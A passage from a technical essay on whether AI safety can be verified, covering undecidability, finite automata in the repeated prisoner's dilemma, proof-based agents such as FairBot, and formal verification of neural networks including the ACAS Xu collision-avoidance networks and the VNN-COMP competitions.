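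Studying a single program is also not enough if that program accepts any input. A universal Turing machine is a single program, but no method can decide for every input whether it halts. Step 3 of the argument applies this to AI. CSER replies that designers could build a capable system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also imitate any Turing machine, but chooses calculations for a reason. An assistant that runs whatever code its users supply does run arbitrary programs, so its designer would have to limit what that code can do or how long it can run.

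### Programs that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose restricting the class of systems. Instead of testing an arbitrary system afterwards, designers would build it from components and operations with proven properties, and make sure that it always halts. The preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes several ways to do this:

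- **Check every input.** A network that takes L bits of input has 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a program can test them all. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 10²³⁶ inputs.
- **Filter the output.** A second program, the judge, inspects each output and replaces any that it rejects with a default output that it accepts.
- **Limit the loops.** A language model that writes one word at a time may never choose to stop, so the software around it sets a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs a limit of its own.

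The filter guarantees that every output passes the judge, but it needs a default output that is acceptable in every situation. "Do nothing", for example, is a poor default for an aircraft in flight. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that results from a sequence of individually acceptable outputs.

Safety can be undecidable even for a class of programs that always halt. For any Turing machine M, we can write a program that takes a number k, runs M for up to k steps, and prints "bad" if M has halted by then and "good" otherwise. This program halts for every k, and it prints "bad" for some k exactly when M halts. So no method can decide, for all such programs, whether they ever print "bad".

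A fixed limit on the number of steps makes an agent's behaviour decidable, as with a controller that switches off after 1,000 steps. The networks that Melo and colleagues describe can also be tested completely, because their inputs have a fixed size. Melo and colleagues point out that a decidable system isn't necessarily safe, since deciding its behaviour may show that it is unsafe.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a complete check covers only one finite system. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. A system that rewrites itself might become any of many finite systems, so a check of the present version might not cover the next.

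This objection holds only if the system can gain memory. If the program's text is stored in the same fixed memory as its data, every rewritten version is already one of the configurations to check. If the system can add hardware, the developer could require a checked proof before each change takes effect, though this would block some safe changes. Gumbau Mezquita says such measures sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, which is fair, but they may be worth it.

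### All 4,096 games between two-state agents

The behaviour of very small agents with finite memory can always be decided. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Commonly, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the repeated game, they play round after round, and each sees what the other did.

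*Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) models the players as finite automata, an approach Robert Aumann proposed in 1981. Each state of an automaton has an action, and the opponent's last action determines the next state.

If an automaton has two states and always starts in state 1, there are 2² ways to assign an action to each state. Each of the four combinations of state and opponent's action leads to one of two states, so there are 2⁴ ways to choose the next states. That makes 4 × 16 = 64 automata. They have only 26 different strategies because many automata behave identically. For example, any automaton that plays C in both states always cooperates, whatever its other rules are.

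There are 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs. Each pair has four joint states, (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and the current joint state determines all later play. A joint state must therefore recur by round 5, and play then repeats forever.

Here are four of the automata:

| Automaton | State 1 | State 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | C | D | 1 after the opponent plays C, 2 after D |
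| Suspicious tit for tat | D | C | 2 after the opponent plays C, 1 after D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | 2 after the opponent plays D, then stays there |
| Alternator | C | D | always changes |

The next table shows how two games proceed. Each entry lists the players' states and then their actions, both in the order the players appear in the heading.

| Round | Tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat | Grim trigger and alternator |
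|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1): C, D | (1, 1): C, C |
| 2 | (2, 2): D, C | (1, 2): C, D |
| 3 | (1, 1): C, D | (2, 1): D, C |
| 4 | (2, 2): D, C | (2, 2): D, D |
| 5 | (1, 1): C, D | (2, 1): D, C |

In the first game, the players take turns defecting forever, and each averages 2.5 per round. In the second, rounds 3 and 4 repeat forever, so grim trigger averages 3 and the alternator 0.5.

Suppose the safety property is that the players never both defect. It holds for the first game, because neither of the two joint states in its cycle involves two defections. It fails for the second in round 4. The counts for all 4,096 pairs are:

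| First round in which both defect | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 448 |
| 3 | 96 |
| 4 | 24 |
| Never | 2,504 |

Most failures come early but a few come late, as with halting in five-state Turing machines. A three-round test would miss 24 unsafe pairs, including the pairing of grim trigger with the alternator. A four-round test proves whether a pair is safe, because no new joint state can appear after the fourth round.

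A similar method can cover opponents of any size. Muhammad and Joseph give a proof, based on earlier work by Abreu and Rubinstein, that treats an automaton's states as points on a map and the opponent's actions as routes between them. The opponent's best long-run average comes from a cycle that visits no state twice. Tit for tat has only three such cycles. The opponent averages 3 by always cooperating, 1 by always defecting, and 2.5 by alternating. So no opponent can average more than 3 against tit for tat in the long run, however much memory it has.

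### Adding unlimited counters

Suppose each agent also has a few counters, which hold whole numbers of any size. The agent can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, and check whether it is zero. Its table of rules is still finite. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky proved that a machine of this kind can imitate any Turing machine.

To see how, treat the tape on each side of the head as a binary number, with the nearest cell as the last digit. After step 4, the five-state champion is in state A on a 1, with two 1s to its left and one to its right. The left number is 3 (11 in binary) and the right number is 1. The rule 1LC writes a 1 and moves left, with these effects:

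- The right number doubles and gains 1 for the symbol just written, so it becomes 3.
- The left number is halved to 1, and the remainder, 1, is the symbol now under the head.

To double the number in a counter, the machine repeatedly subtracts 1 from that counter and adds 2 to a spare one until the original reaches zero. To halve it, the machine subtracts 2 and adds 1 instead. Three counters are therefore enough. Minsky reduced them to two by storing the numbers a, b and c as the single number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ, so that adding 1 to b means multiplying by 3.

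An agent with counters can simulate a Turing machine M while it plays. Suppose it cooperates in every round until M halts, then defects forever, and its opponent always cooperates. The agent eventually defects if and only if M halts, and its long-run average payoff is 5 if M halts and 3 if it doesn't. No program can therefore predict, for every pair of agents with counters, whether an agent will ever defect or what its average payoff will be. Wolfram likewise notes in *A New Kind of Science* that it can be undecidable which of two arbitrary programs will win more often over infinitely many moves.

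### Finite but far too large

Limiting the counters makes every question about the game decidable again, but the limit may be too large to be useful. A five-state machine confined to the 12,289 cells that the five-state champion visits has 5 × 12,289 × 2¹²²⁸⁹ possible configurations, or about 10³⁷⁰⁴. If we know only that a machine stays within those cells, we might have to run it for that many steps to be sure that it never halts. The champion goes through fewer than 50 million configurations.

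Melo and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest limiting a system to something like 2⁸⁰ steps, rather than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ that a memory of one million bits allows. But even 2⁸⁰ steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

The number of configurations grows quickly because the possibilities for each part of a system multiply. A lift that serves ten floors can be at any of them, with its doors open or closed, and can be going up, going down or standing still. It has ten buttons inside and 18 on the landings, each either lit or unlit. That makes 10 × 2 × 3 × 2²⁸, or about 16 billion configurations. A second lift that shares the landing buttons raises the number to about 990 trillion. People who verify software call this growth the state explosion.

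Suppose a short list of rules describes how n bits of memory change. Deciding whether the system can ever reach a bad configuration is called the reachability problem, and in complexity theory it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and that every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently.

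Reachability is in PSPACE because checking it takes little memory. If the system receives no input, a program can run it, count the steps, and stop after 2ⁿ of them. The program needs n bits for the current configuration and about n more for the counter. A computer with roughly twice the system's memory is therefore enough in this case, although Melo and colleagues suggest that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger one.

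If the system has inputs, there may be too many runs to follow. The program instead checks whether the system can get from one configuration to another in 2ᵏ steps by trying every possible halfway point and checking each half the same way. It stores only one halfway point for each level of halving, so about n² bits are enough.

Every problem in PSPACE can also be turned into a reachability problem. Each configuration records, in bits, the memory of a program that solves the problem within its memory limit, and the bad configuration is the one in which the program answers "yes". The rules stay short because each step changes only a small part of the memory. A fast method for reachability would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, including every problem in NP.

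Gumbau Mezquita concludes that verification can be intractable even for a fixed finite system, assuming that P, the class of problems with efficient solutions, differs from PSPACE. That assumption rules out an efficient method that works for all cases, but it doesn't establish the paper's stronger claim that some cases take exponential time.

Like the halting problem, this result is about all systems rather than a particular one. A program that fails when its 100-bit counter overflows would run for about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second before failing, but anyone who reads the program can see that it will fail. If the program reset its counter at 1,000, the rule "the counter never exceeds 1,000" would prove it safe without visiting each configuration. Closed sets do the same for Turing machines with unlimited tapes. In practice, a short invariant can be more useful than knowing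 that memory is finite.

### Recurrent networks and unlimited precision

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in a fixed number of steps, but a recurrent network feeds its results back into itself and can run forever. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. A network with 886 units can simulate a universal Turing machine.

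The network can store half of a tape in the value of a single unit, for example as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for a 1. A tape half that reads 1, 0 outwards from the head becomes 3/4 + 1/16, or 13/16. To put another symbol in front, the network divides the value by 4 and adds 1/4 or 3/4. To remove the front symbol, it multiplies by 4 and subtracts 1 or 3. The front symbol can always be determined from the value, because fractions of at least 3/4 start with a 1 and fractions below 1/2 start with a 0.

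This requires unlimited precision, because every symbol takes two binary digits. An ordinary 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision and can hold about 12 symbols. The network would need about 24,600 digits to store the champion's 12,289 cells this way.

A recurrent network on a real computer is therefore a finite automaton, though often an enormous one. For example, 24 units of 32 bits each allow up to 2⁷⁶⁸ configurations, or about 10²³¹. If the network can also write to files and read them back, the files are part of its memory, and the number of configurations is finite only if the storage is.

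### Agents that reason about proofs

Restrictions other than limited memory can also make behaviour decidable. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied agents that play a single round after reading each other's source code. If each agent simulated the other, neither would ever finish, because each simulation would contain another. The agents look for proofs instead.

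The simplest example is FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. DefectBot always defects, and CooperateBot always cooperates.

A FairBot cooperates if and only if there is a proof that the other agent will, and Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. By the theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both FairBots cooperate". A proof of X would include a proof that each one cooperates, so by their rules both would cooperate and X would be true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so it also proves X, and both FairBots cooperate.

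No general method can decide what Peano arithmetic can prove. But FairBot belongs to a class called modal agents, for which the outcome can always be calculated. A modal agent's choice depends only on whether certain statements about what the opponent does against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents have proofs.

The calculation evaluates the statements at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, "X has a proof" counts as true if X is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement counts as having a proof at that level, as it would if arithmetic were inconsistent. From some level onward the agent's choice stops changing, and that is the choice it actually makes.

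For two FairBots:

- **Level 0:** Every statement counts as having a proof, so both cooperate.
- **Level 1:** Both cooperated at level 0, so both statements still count as having proofs, and both cooperate.
- **Later levels:** The same reasoning applies each time, so the result is mutual cooperation.

For FairBot against DefectBot:

- **Level 0:** "DefectBot cooperates" counts as having a proof, so FairBot cooperates. DefectBot defects, as it does at every level.
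- **Level 1:** DefectBot defected at level 0, so the statement no longer counts as having a proof, and FairBot defects.
- **Later levels:** The statement is still false at level 0, so FairBot always defects.

The truth values always stop changing at some level. As the level rises, "X has a proof" can change from true to false but never back, because a single lower level at which X is false makes it false. If two neighbouring levels agree on all such statements, every later level agrees as well. A match that involves k of these statements therefore settles by level k, much as a game between two-state automata repeats by round 5.

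FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would score more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. This second proof may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot.

These results hold in general only when both players are modal agents. Suppose FairBot meets a program that runs a Turing machine M and cooperates once M halts. If M halts, a record of its run gives a proof that the program will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates. If M never halts, there is no such proof, and FairBot defects. Predicting FairBot's move against every possible program would therefore solve the halting problem.

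### Which agents the restrictions exclude

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted classes because they believe that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change require unrestricted programs. They don't show that any of these problems needs unlimited memory, and all existing computers have finite memory. But a system that could help with these problems would probably be far too large to check exhaustively, so their objection is stronger in practice than in theory.

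Each restriction rules out some behaviour. No finite automaton can cooperate exactly when its opponent has cooperated at least as often as it has defected, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. An automaton with a counter that stops at 1,000 behaves correctly until the difference exceeds 1,000. A fixed step limit excludes any controller that has to run indefinitely. Restarting the controller helps only if its memory and surroundings return to a known condition, because otherwise the restarts form another unlimited loop.

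The definition of modal agents excludes any agent that responds to how its opponent's code is written. One example is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that such an agent is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. Losing CliqueBot therefore matters little. FairBot, by contrast, can cooperate even with a version of itself in another programming language.

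Other exclusions matter more. Modal agents can't use probabilities, so they can't cooperate with an opponent that is merely very likely to cooperate. They also can't check conditions on all possible agents, so a modal agent can't, for example, make its cooperation depend on a proof that no agent can exploit its opponent. Barasz and colleagues left open whether there is a tractable way to study agents that check such conditions.

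## Proving properties of small neural networks and policies

A neural network that takes five 32-bit numbers has about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs, too many to test even though the network does only a fixed amount of arithmetic on each one. Verification programs instead prove that every input in one region produces an output in another. One statement of this kind is that the network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The input region contains every combination of distance, angle and speed that counts as near and approaching from the left. The output region contains every set of scores in which the strong right turn has the best score.

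### Bounding and splitting

Most small networks consist of layers of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. It then usually applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

A network with two such units computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method works out an interval for each unit. Each unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, which is true but too weak to prove the bound. The real maximum is 1, because x and −x can't both be positive. The method misses this because it computes each interval separately, which allows for an impossible case where x is 1 for one unit and −1 for the other.

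Splitting the region at x = 0 removes the impossible case:

- If x is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is at most 1.
- If x is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is at most 1.

Together these cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.5.

A better bound can make the split unnecessary. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most the straight line (z + 1)/2. So ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. Such bounds take more work than intervals, but they preserve information about how each unit depends on x.

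Most verification programs combine these ideas:

1. Search for a counterexample by trying inputs that seem likely to violate the property. If one does, the property is false.
2. Compute bounds on the output for the whole region. If they satisfy the property, it is true.
3. Otherwise, split the region into parts. The program can cut the range of an input, or treat the cases in which a unit's input is positive and negative separately.
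4. Repeat the procedure on each part.

This closely resembles the deciders for Turing machines. Like a decider's closed set, the bounds may include cases that never occur. A counterexample corresponds to HALT, a bound tight enough to prove the property to NONHALT, and a bound too loose to prove it to UNKNOWN.

The network problem is easier in two ways. An ordinary feed-forward network stops after its last layer, so the proof needs no induction over an endless run. Splitting on units is also guaranteed to succeed eventually, at least in exact arithmetic, while no decider for Turing machines has such a guarantee. Once every unit is on a known side of zero, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its exact maximum.

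### How many splits?

With 300 units, each with an input that may be positive or negative, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs usually need to check far fewer. If a unit's input can't change sign within the region, the unit is stable and needs no split, and each split may make other units stable.

The number of unstable units depends on both what the network computes and how it is written. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x + 2) is stable, while ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 2 gives the same output with two unstable units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a program called Relusplitter that makes test problems harder by destabilising units without changing what the network computes.

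In the worst case, though, verification is hard. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that it is NP-complete even for simple properties. The problem is in NP because a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once, and it is complete because every other problem in NP can be translated into it.

One such translation starts from a list of true-or-false conditions, each with three parts, such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether any choice of values satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. Adding one such unit for each condition counts the failures. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, we also add a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable a, which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The total is 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. Proving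 that the output is always above 0 therefore proves that no solution exists.

NP-completeness doesn't determine how fast the running time has to grow. The exponential time hypothesis used to give a lower bound, that the time needed to solve such lists of conditions must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Shock, vindication, regret* (AFP, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their AI models had disproved the hypothesis. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its proof with a formal version in Lean, and adds that a disproof doesn't show that P equals NP or give a practical shortcut for every hard problem. Lower bounds for network verification should therefore no longer rest on the hypothesis. The NP-completeness result never relied on it.

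### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The best-known test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second). The designers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns that it would need too much memory for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 networks to replace the table. Together, the networks need less than three megabytes.

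Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. Its five inputs are the distance, two angles and two speeds, and it has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It scores each possible piece of advice, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a failure between the tested points.

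Katz and colleagues wrote a program, also called Reluplex, to prove properties of these networks. Earlier specialised tools could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex represents each ReLU as a pair of numbers, its input and its output, and temporarily allows pairs that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It repairs one violation at a time and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times.

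They illustrate the search with equations for the same two-unit network as above. The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1:

1. Start with every number at 0. Since y is too small, raise it to 0.5.
2. The two unit outputs must add up to y, so raise the output of ReLU(x) to 0.5.
3. That output no longer matches its input, so raise the input to 0.5 as well.
4. This input is x itself, so x becomes 0.5. The other unit's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0.

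Every equation now holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and the program never had to split.

On the aircraft networks, the results were:

| Property | Checks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | 1 holds, 35 fail | 23 hours |
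| 3 and 4: with an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 84 | all hold | 11 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: the advice is consistent within a particular region | 4 | all hold | 89 hours |
| 7: with a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | none given |
| 8: with a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the advice is "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | fails | 11 hours |

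The 166 checks that finished took about ten days of computing in total. The program made about three million splits across the whole set. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. In those cases, the property poorly described what the designers wanted.

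The 2026 competition used the same networks and properties, with the first four properties applied to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 checks. Three programs settled every check within the limit of 116 seconds each, including those that had timed out in 2017, and found that 139 hold and 47 fail. One of the three, PyRAT, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 checks, which appear to test property 1 on each network. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 networks for which it proved that property. PyRAT was therefore several thousand times faster, and faster hardware explains only part of the difference.

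### What the best programs leave unsettled

The competition has also grown. In 2025, eight teams entered and the main track had 16 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, eleven teams entered and the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 checks.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Here are the winner's results on some of the sets:

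| Networks | Weights in each | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly one-bit weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

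The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The program settled every check on VGG16, a network with 138 million weights, but only 123 of 200 on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region that a property covers. Some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel change, while the transformer properties let every pixel change slightly. The transformer set also excluded the cases that a simple method could prove.

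Another entrant, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer checks. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another program produces a valid counterexample, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets. Such a claim is much weaker evidence than a proof that a proof assistant has checked.

The results of SuperSimple, an entry that looks for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, suggest that splitting matters more for proving properties than for refuting them. SuperSimple refuted 1,007 properties, 85 per cent as many as the winner, but proved only 544, 27 per cent as many. Methods that need little computation did far better on the five-state Turing machines, where the first pass settled nearly 97 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Turing machine list includes every easy case, while several of the competition's designers deliberately left easy cases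 out.

Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it doesn't remove the hard cases. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks, 10,000 per network. It timed out on 2,994, or about 5 per cent. The task was to prove that no small change to an image's pixels could change the network's correct answer. For two of the networks, the results were:

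| Network | Correct on ordinary images | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The standard network has the higher proved figure, but the wider one may be more robust. If both networks were robust in every case where the check timed out, the wider network would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard one 72.6 per cent. We would have to settle more of those checks to know which is more robust.

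Kaulen then made a competition set of 60 checks from these networks, 18 of which had timed out at 1,000 seconds. The winner proved 27 and refuted 11, leaving 22 unsettled. On these networks, proving that there is no flaw takes much more computation than finding one. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples, but it proved nothing.

### From one piece of advice to a whole flight

All these proofs concern a single use of a network. But a collision-avoidance system gives advice repeatedly, and each piece of advice changes the next input. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on ARCH-COMP, a companion competition for such closed loops. That year, four programs worked on 12 problems.

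The usual method tracks the set of states the system could be in over time. It begins with every allowed starting state, bounds the network's output over those states, works out which states the system could reach one step later, and repeats. Any looseness in the bounds carries over to the next step and can grow.

Suppose a device is at position x relative to its target, with x between −1 and 1. A network with the same two units as before outputs the correction u = −½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x), which always equals −x/2. The next position is x + u, or x/2, so after ten steps the device is within a thousandth of its target.

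The interval computed for the position grows by half at every step, even though the real device is settling down. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between −½ and ½. If we ignore the link between x and u, the next position lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After two steps the limits are ±2.25, and after ten steps they are about ±58.

Splitting at x = 0 repairs this as well:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then u is between −½ and 0, and the next position is between −½ and 1.
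- If x is between −1 and 0, then u is between 0 and ½, and the next position is between −1 and ½.

Both results lie between −1 and 1, so this interval is a closed set. The device never leaves it, however long it runs. Following the reachable set for ten steps would have proved nothing about later steps.

Real systems are much harder. They have several dimensions, and splitting at every step can double the number of sets, so one set can become 1,024 after ten steps. Many programs therefore use shapes that record how the quantities depend on one another, as the straight-line bounds do.

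Proving properties of single pieces of advice doesn't prove that a whole flight is safe. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran examined the whole control loop for the 45 aircraft networks. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from collisions, much like the Backward Reasoning decider. The system would be safe if no backward path reached a situation in which an encounter could begin. A path through cells might be spurious, so when a proof failed, they made the cells smaller until they found collisions that also happen with the original networks.

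Their assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the advice at once, and the intruder only flew straight. In one encounter they list, the intruder starts almost directly behind and closes from 4,208 feet to 1,787 feet in 11 seconds, while the networks keep advising right turns. The 139 properties still hold for these networks, but they don't imply that the aircraft avoid each other.

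### Learned certificates and decision trees

The closed set was easy to guess in the device example, but it isn't for most controllers, so some researchers train another network to describe it. This network, called the certificate, gives every situation a number, and the situations on one side of a threshold form the set. A verification program then has to prove that every situation in the set is safe and leads to a situation in the set.

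To check this, researchers combine the controller, a model of its surroundings and the certificate into one larger network. They can then verify the closed-loop property by analyzing a single evaluation of that network, which the bounding and splitting programs can do.

Ladner and colleagues include 12 such problems in the 2026 competition, under the name cersyve. The tasks have two to six dimensions, and the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 weights. Three programs settled all 12. Six of the certificates were correct and six were wrong. The cersyve developers supply a first attempt and a fine-tuned version for each task, and their full system uses verification to guide the training. As with the certificates for five-state machines, a separate program checks what the search finds, so nobody has to trust the search.

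Another set of problems concerns a simulated drone that has to settle at a target. The certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall at every step. Two programs resolved all 80 checks, of which 68 hold and 12 fail, while no other program resolved more than nine. A small network trained to imitate the physics simulates the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

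Other researchers make verification part of reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards. CORA's developers, who also entered, pass whole sets of inputs through a network during training, and have extended this method to reinforcement learning to make the resulting policies easier to verify.

One can also replace the network with something simpler, such as a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to its input to determine an action. For the device above, a tree that only tests whether x is above 0 could subtract ½ from x if it is and add ½ otherwise. In either case the next position lies between −½ and ½. There are only two cases, one for each endpoint of the tree. In general, the number of cases for one decision grows with the number of endpoints in the tree, while for a network it can double with every unit.

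In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained decision trees to imitate neural policies. They proved that one tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The trees performed as well as the networks in these tasks. Each proof covers only the tree, so the agent has to use the tree instead of the network. A harder task may need a very large tree, and following even a small tree through time can produce a huge number of cases.

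### Proofs that use an explanation

Bounding and splitting don't require knowing what a network is computing, but knowing can make the proof much shorter. Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's method from its weights. The paper compares 102 ways of proving a lower limit on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list.

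There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. The alternative starts from an explanation of how it works. These transformers divide their attention among the numbers in the list, giving larger numbers a larger share, and then copy the number with the largest share to the output.

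A simplified version shows how this shortens the proof. Suppose full attention on a number puts it 10 points ahead of every other answer, and full attention on anything else puts it at most 10 points behind. If the largest number gets a share w of the attention, its lead is at least 10w − 10(1 − w), which is positive when w is more than half. So it is enough to prove that the largest number always gets more than half the attention.

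A number whose score is lower than another's by g gets e⁻ᵍ times as much attention. The list has at most three numbers besides the largest, so if each of them scores more than 1.1 below the largest number, each gets less than a third as much attention as it does, and the largest number gets more than half of the total. The scores also depend on the last number in the list, so we have to check combinations of the last number, the largest number and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, of these combinations, compared with nearly 17 million lists.

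If the check fails whenever the other number is one below the largest, the proof must count every list that contains both as an error, even if the network gets it right. The proof still guarantees an accuracy of at least 93.9 per cent. If the check also fails for numbers two below the largest, this lower bound drops to 88.1 per cent.

Gross and colleagues found evidence of the same trade-off in real networks. Proofs that used more understanding of the network could be shorter, and more faithful explanations gave bounds closer to the true accuracy. The bound can therefore be used to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose, whatever method produced the explanation. In 2024, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to networks that learn group operations, which generalise addition. For one group, their proofs took about a third as long as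 a full test and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks.

The main obstacle is that a network's weights contain small irregularities with no apparent pattern, which the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer at once, and these worst cases compound from one part of the network to the next, as the intervals did for the device. Gross and colleagues studied only transformers with a single attention layer, and even for these they couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. That might work for larger networks, but the result would no longer be guaranteed for every input.

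The proofs about small transformers resemble those about the sporadic Turing machines. To prove that Finned #3 never halts, someone had to discover that its tape stores three numbers in a fixed relation. In both kinds of proof, an account of what the program computes replaces a very long list of cases. For a small transformer, the account only saves time, because the model can always be run on every input list. No exhaustive test was available for Finned #3.

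An error in the explanation also does less damage to a proof about a transformer than to a proof that a Turing machine never halts. If the explanation of a transformer is slightly wrong, the proved accuracy may fall from 93.9 to 88.1 per cent, which is still worth knowing. If the relation for Finned #3 failed in just one reachable case, the whole proof would fail, because it would no longer rule out halting and nonhalting can't be proved in part.

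Many safety properties resemble halting in this respect. A guaranteed accuracy of 93.9 per cent leaves 1,024,254 lists on which the network might be wrong, and one error may be enough to cause an accident. Partial coverage is more useful if the agent can identify which inputs the proof covers. In the simplified example, a few lines of code could detect any list that contains both its largest number and the number one less than it, and pass that list to an ordinary sorting program. A five-state machine has only one starting tape, so a proof cannot cover only some of its inputs.

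## What must still be trusted after a proof is checked

Coq has checked every step of the proof of S(5), so a sceptical reader can skip nearly all of its 37,827 lines. The reader still has to look into whether the formal theorem means what people take it to mean, which Coq can't determine, and whether a bug in Coq could have let a false theorem through.

### The statement and its one axiom

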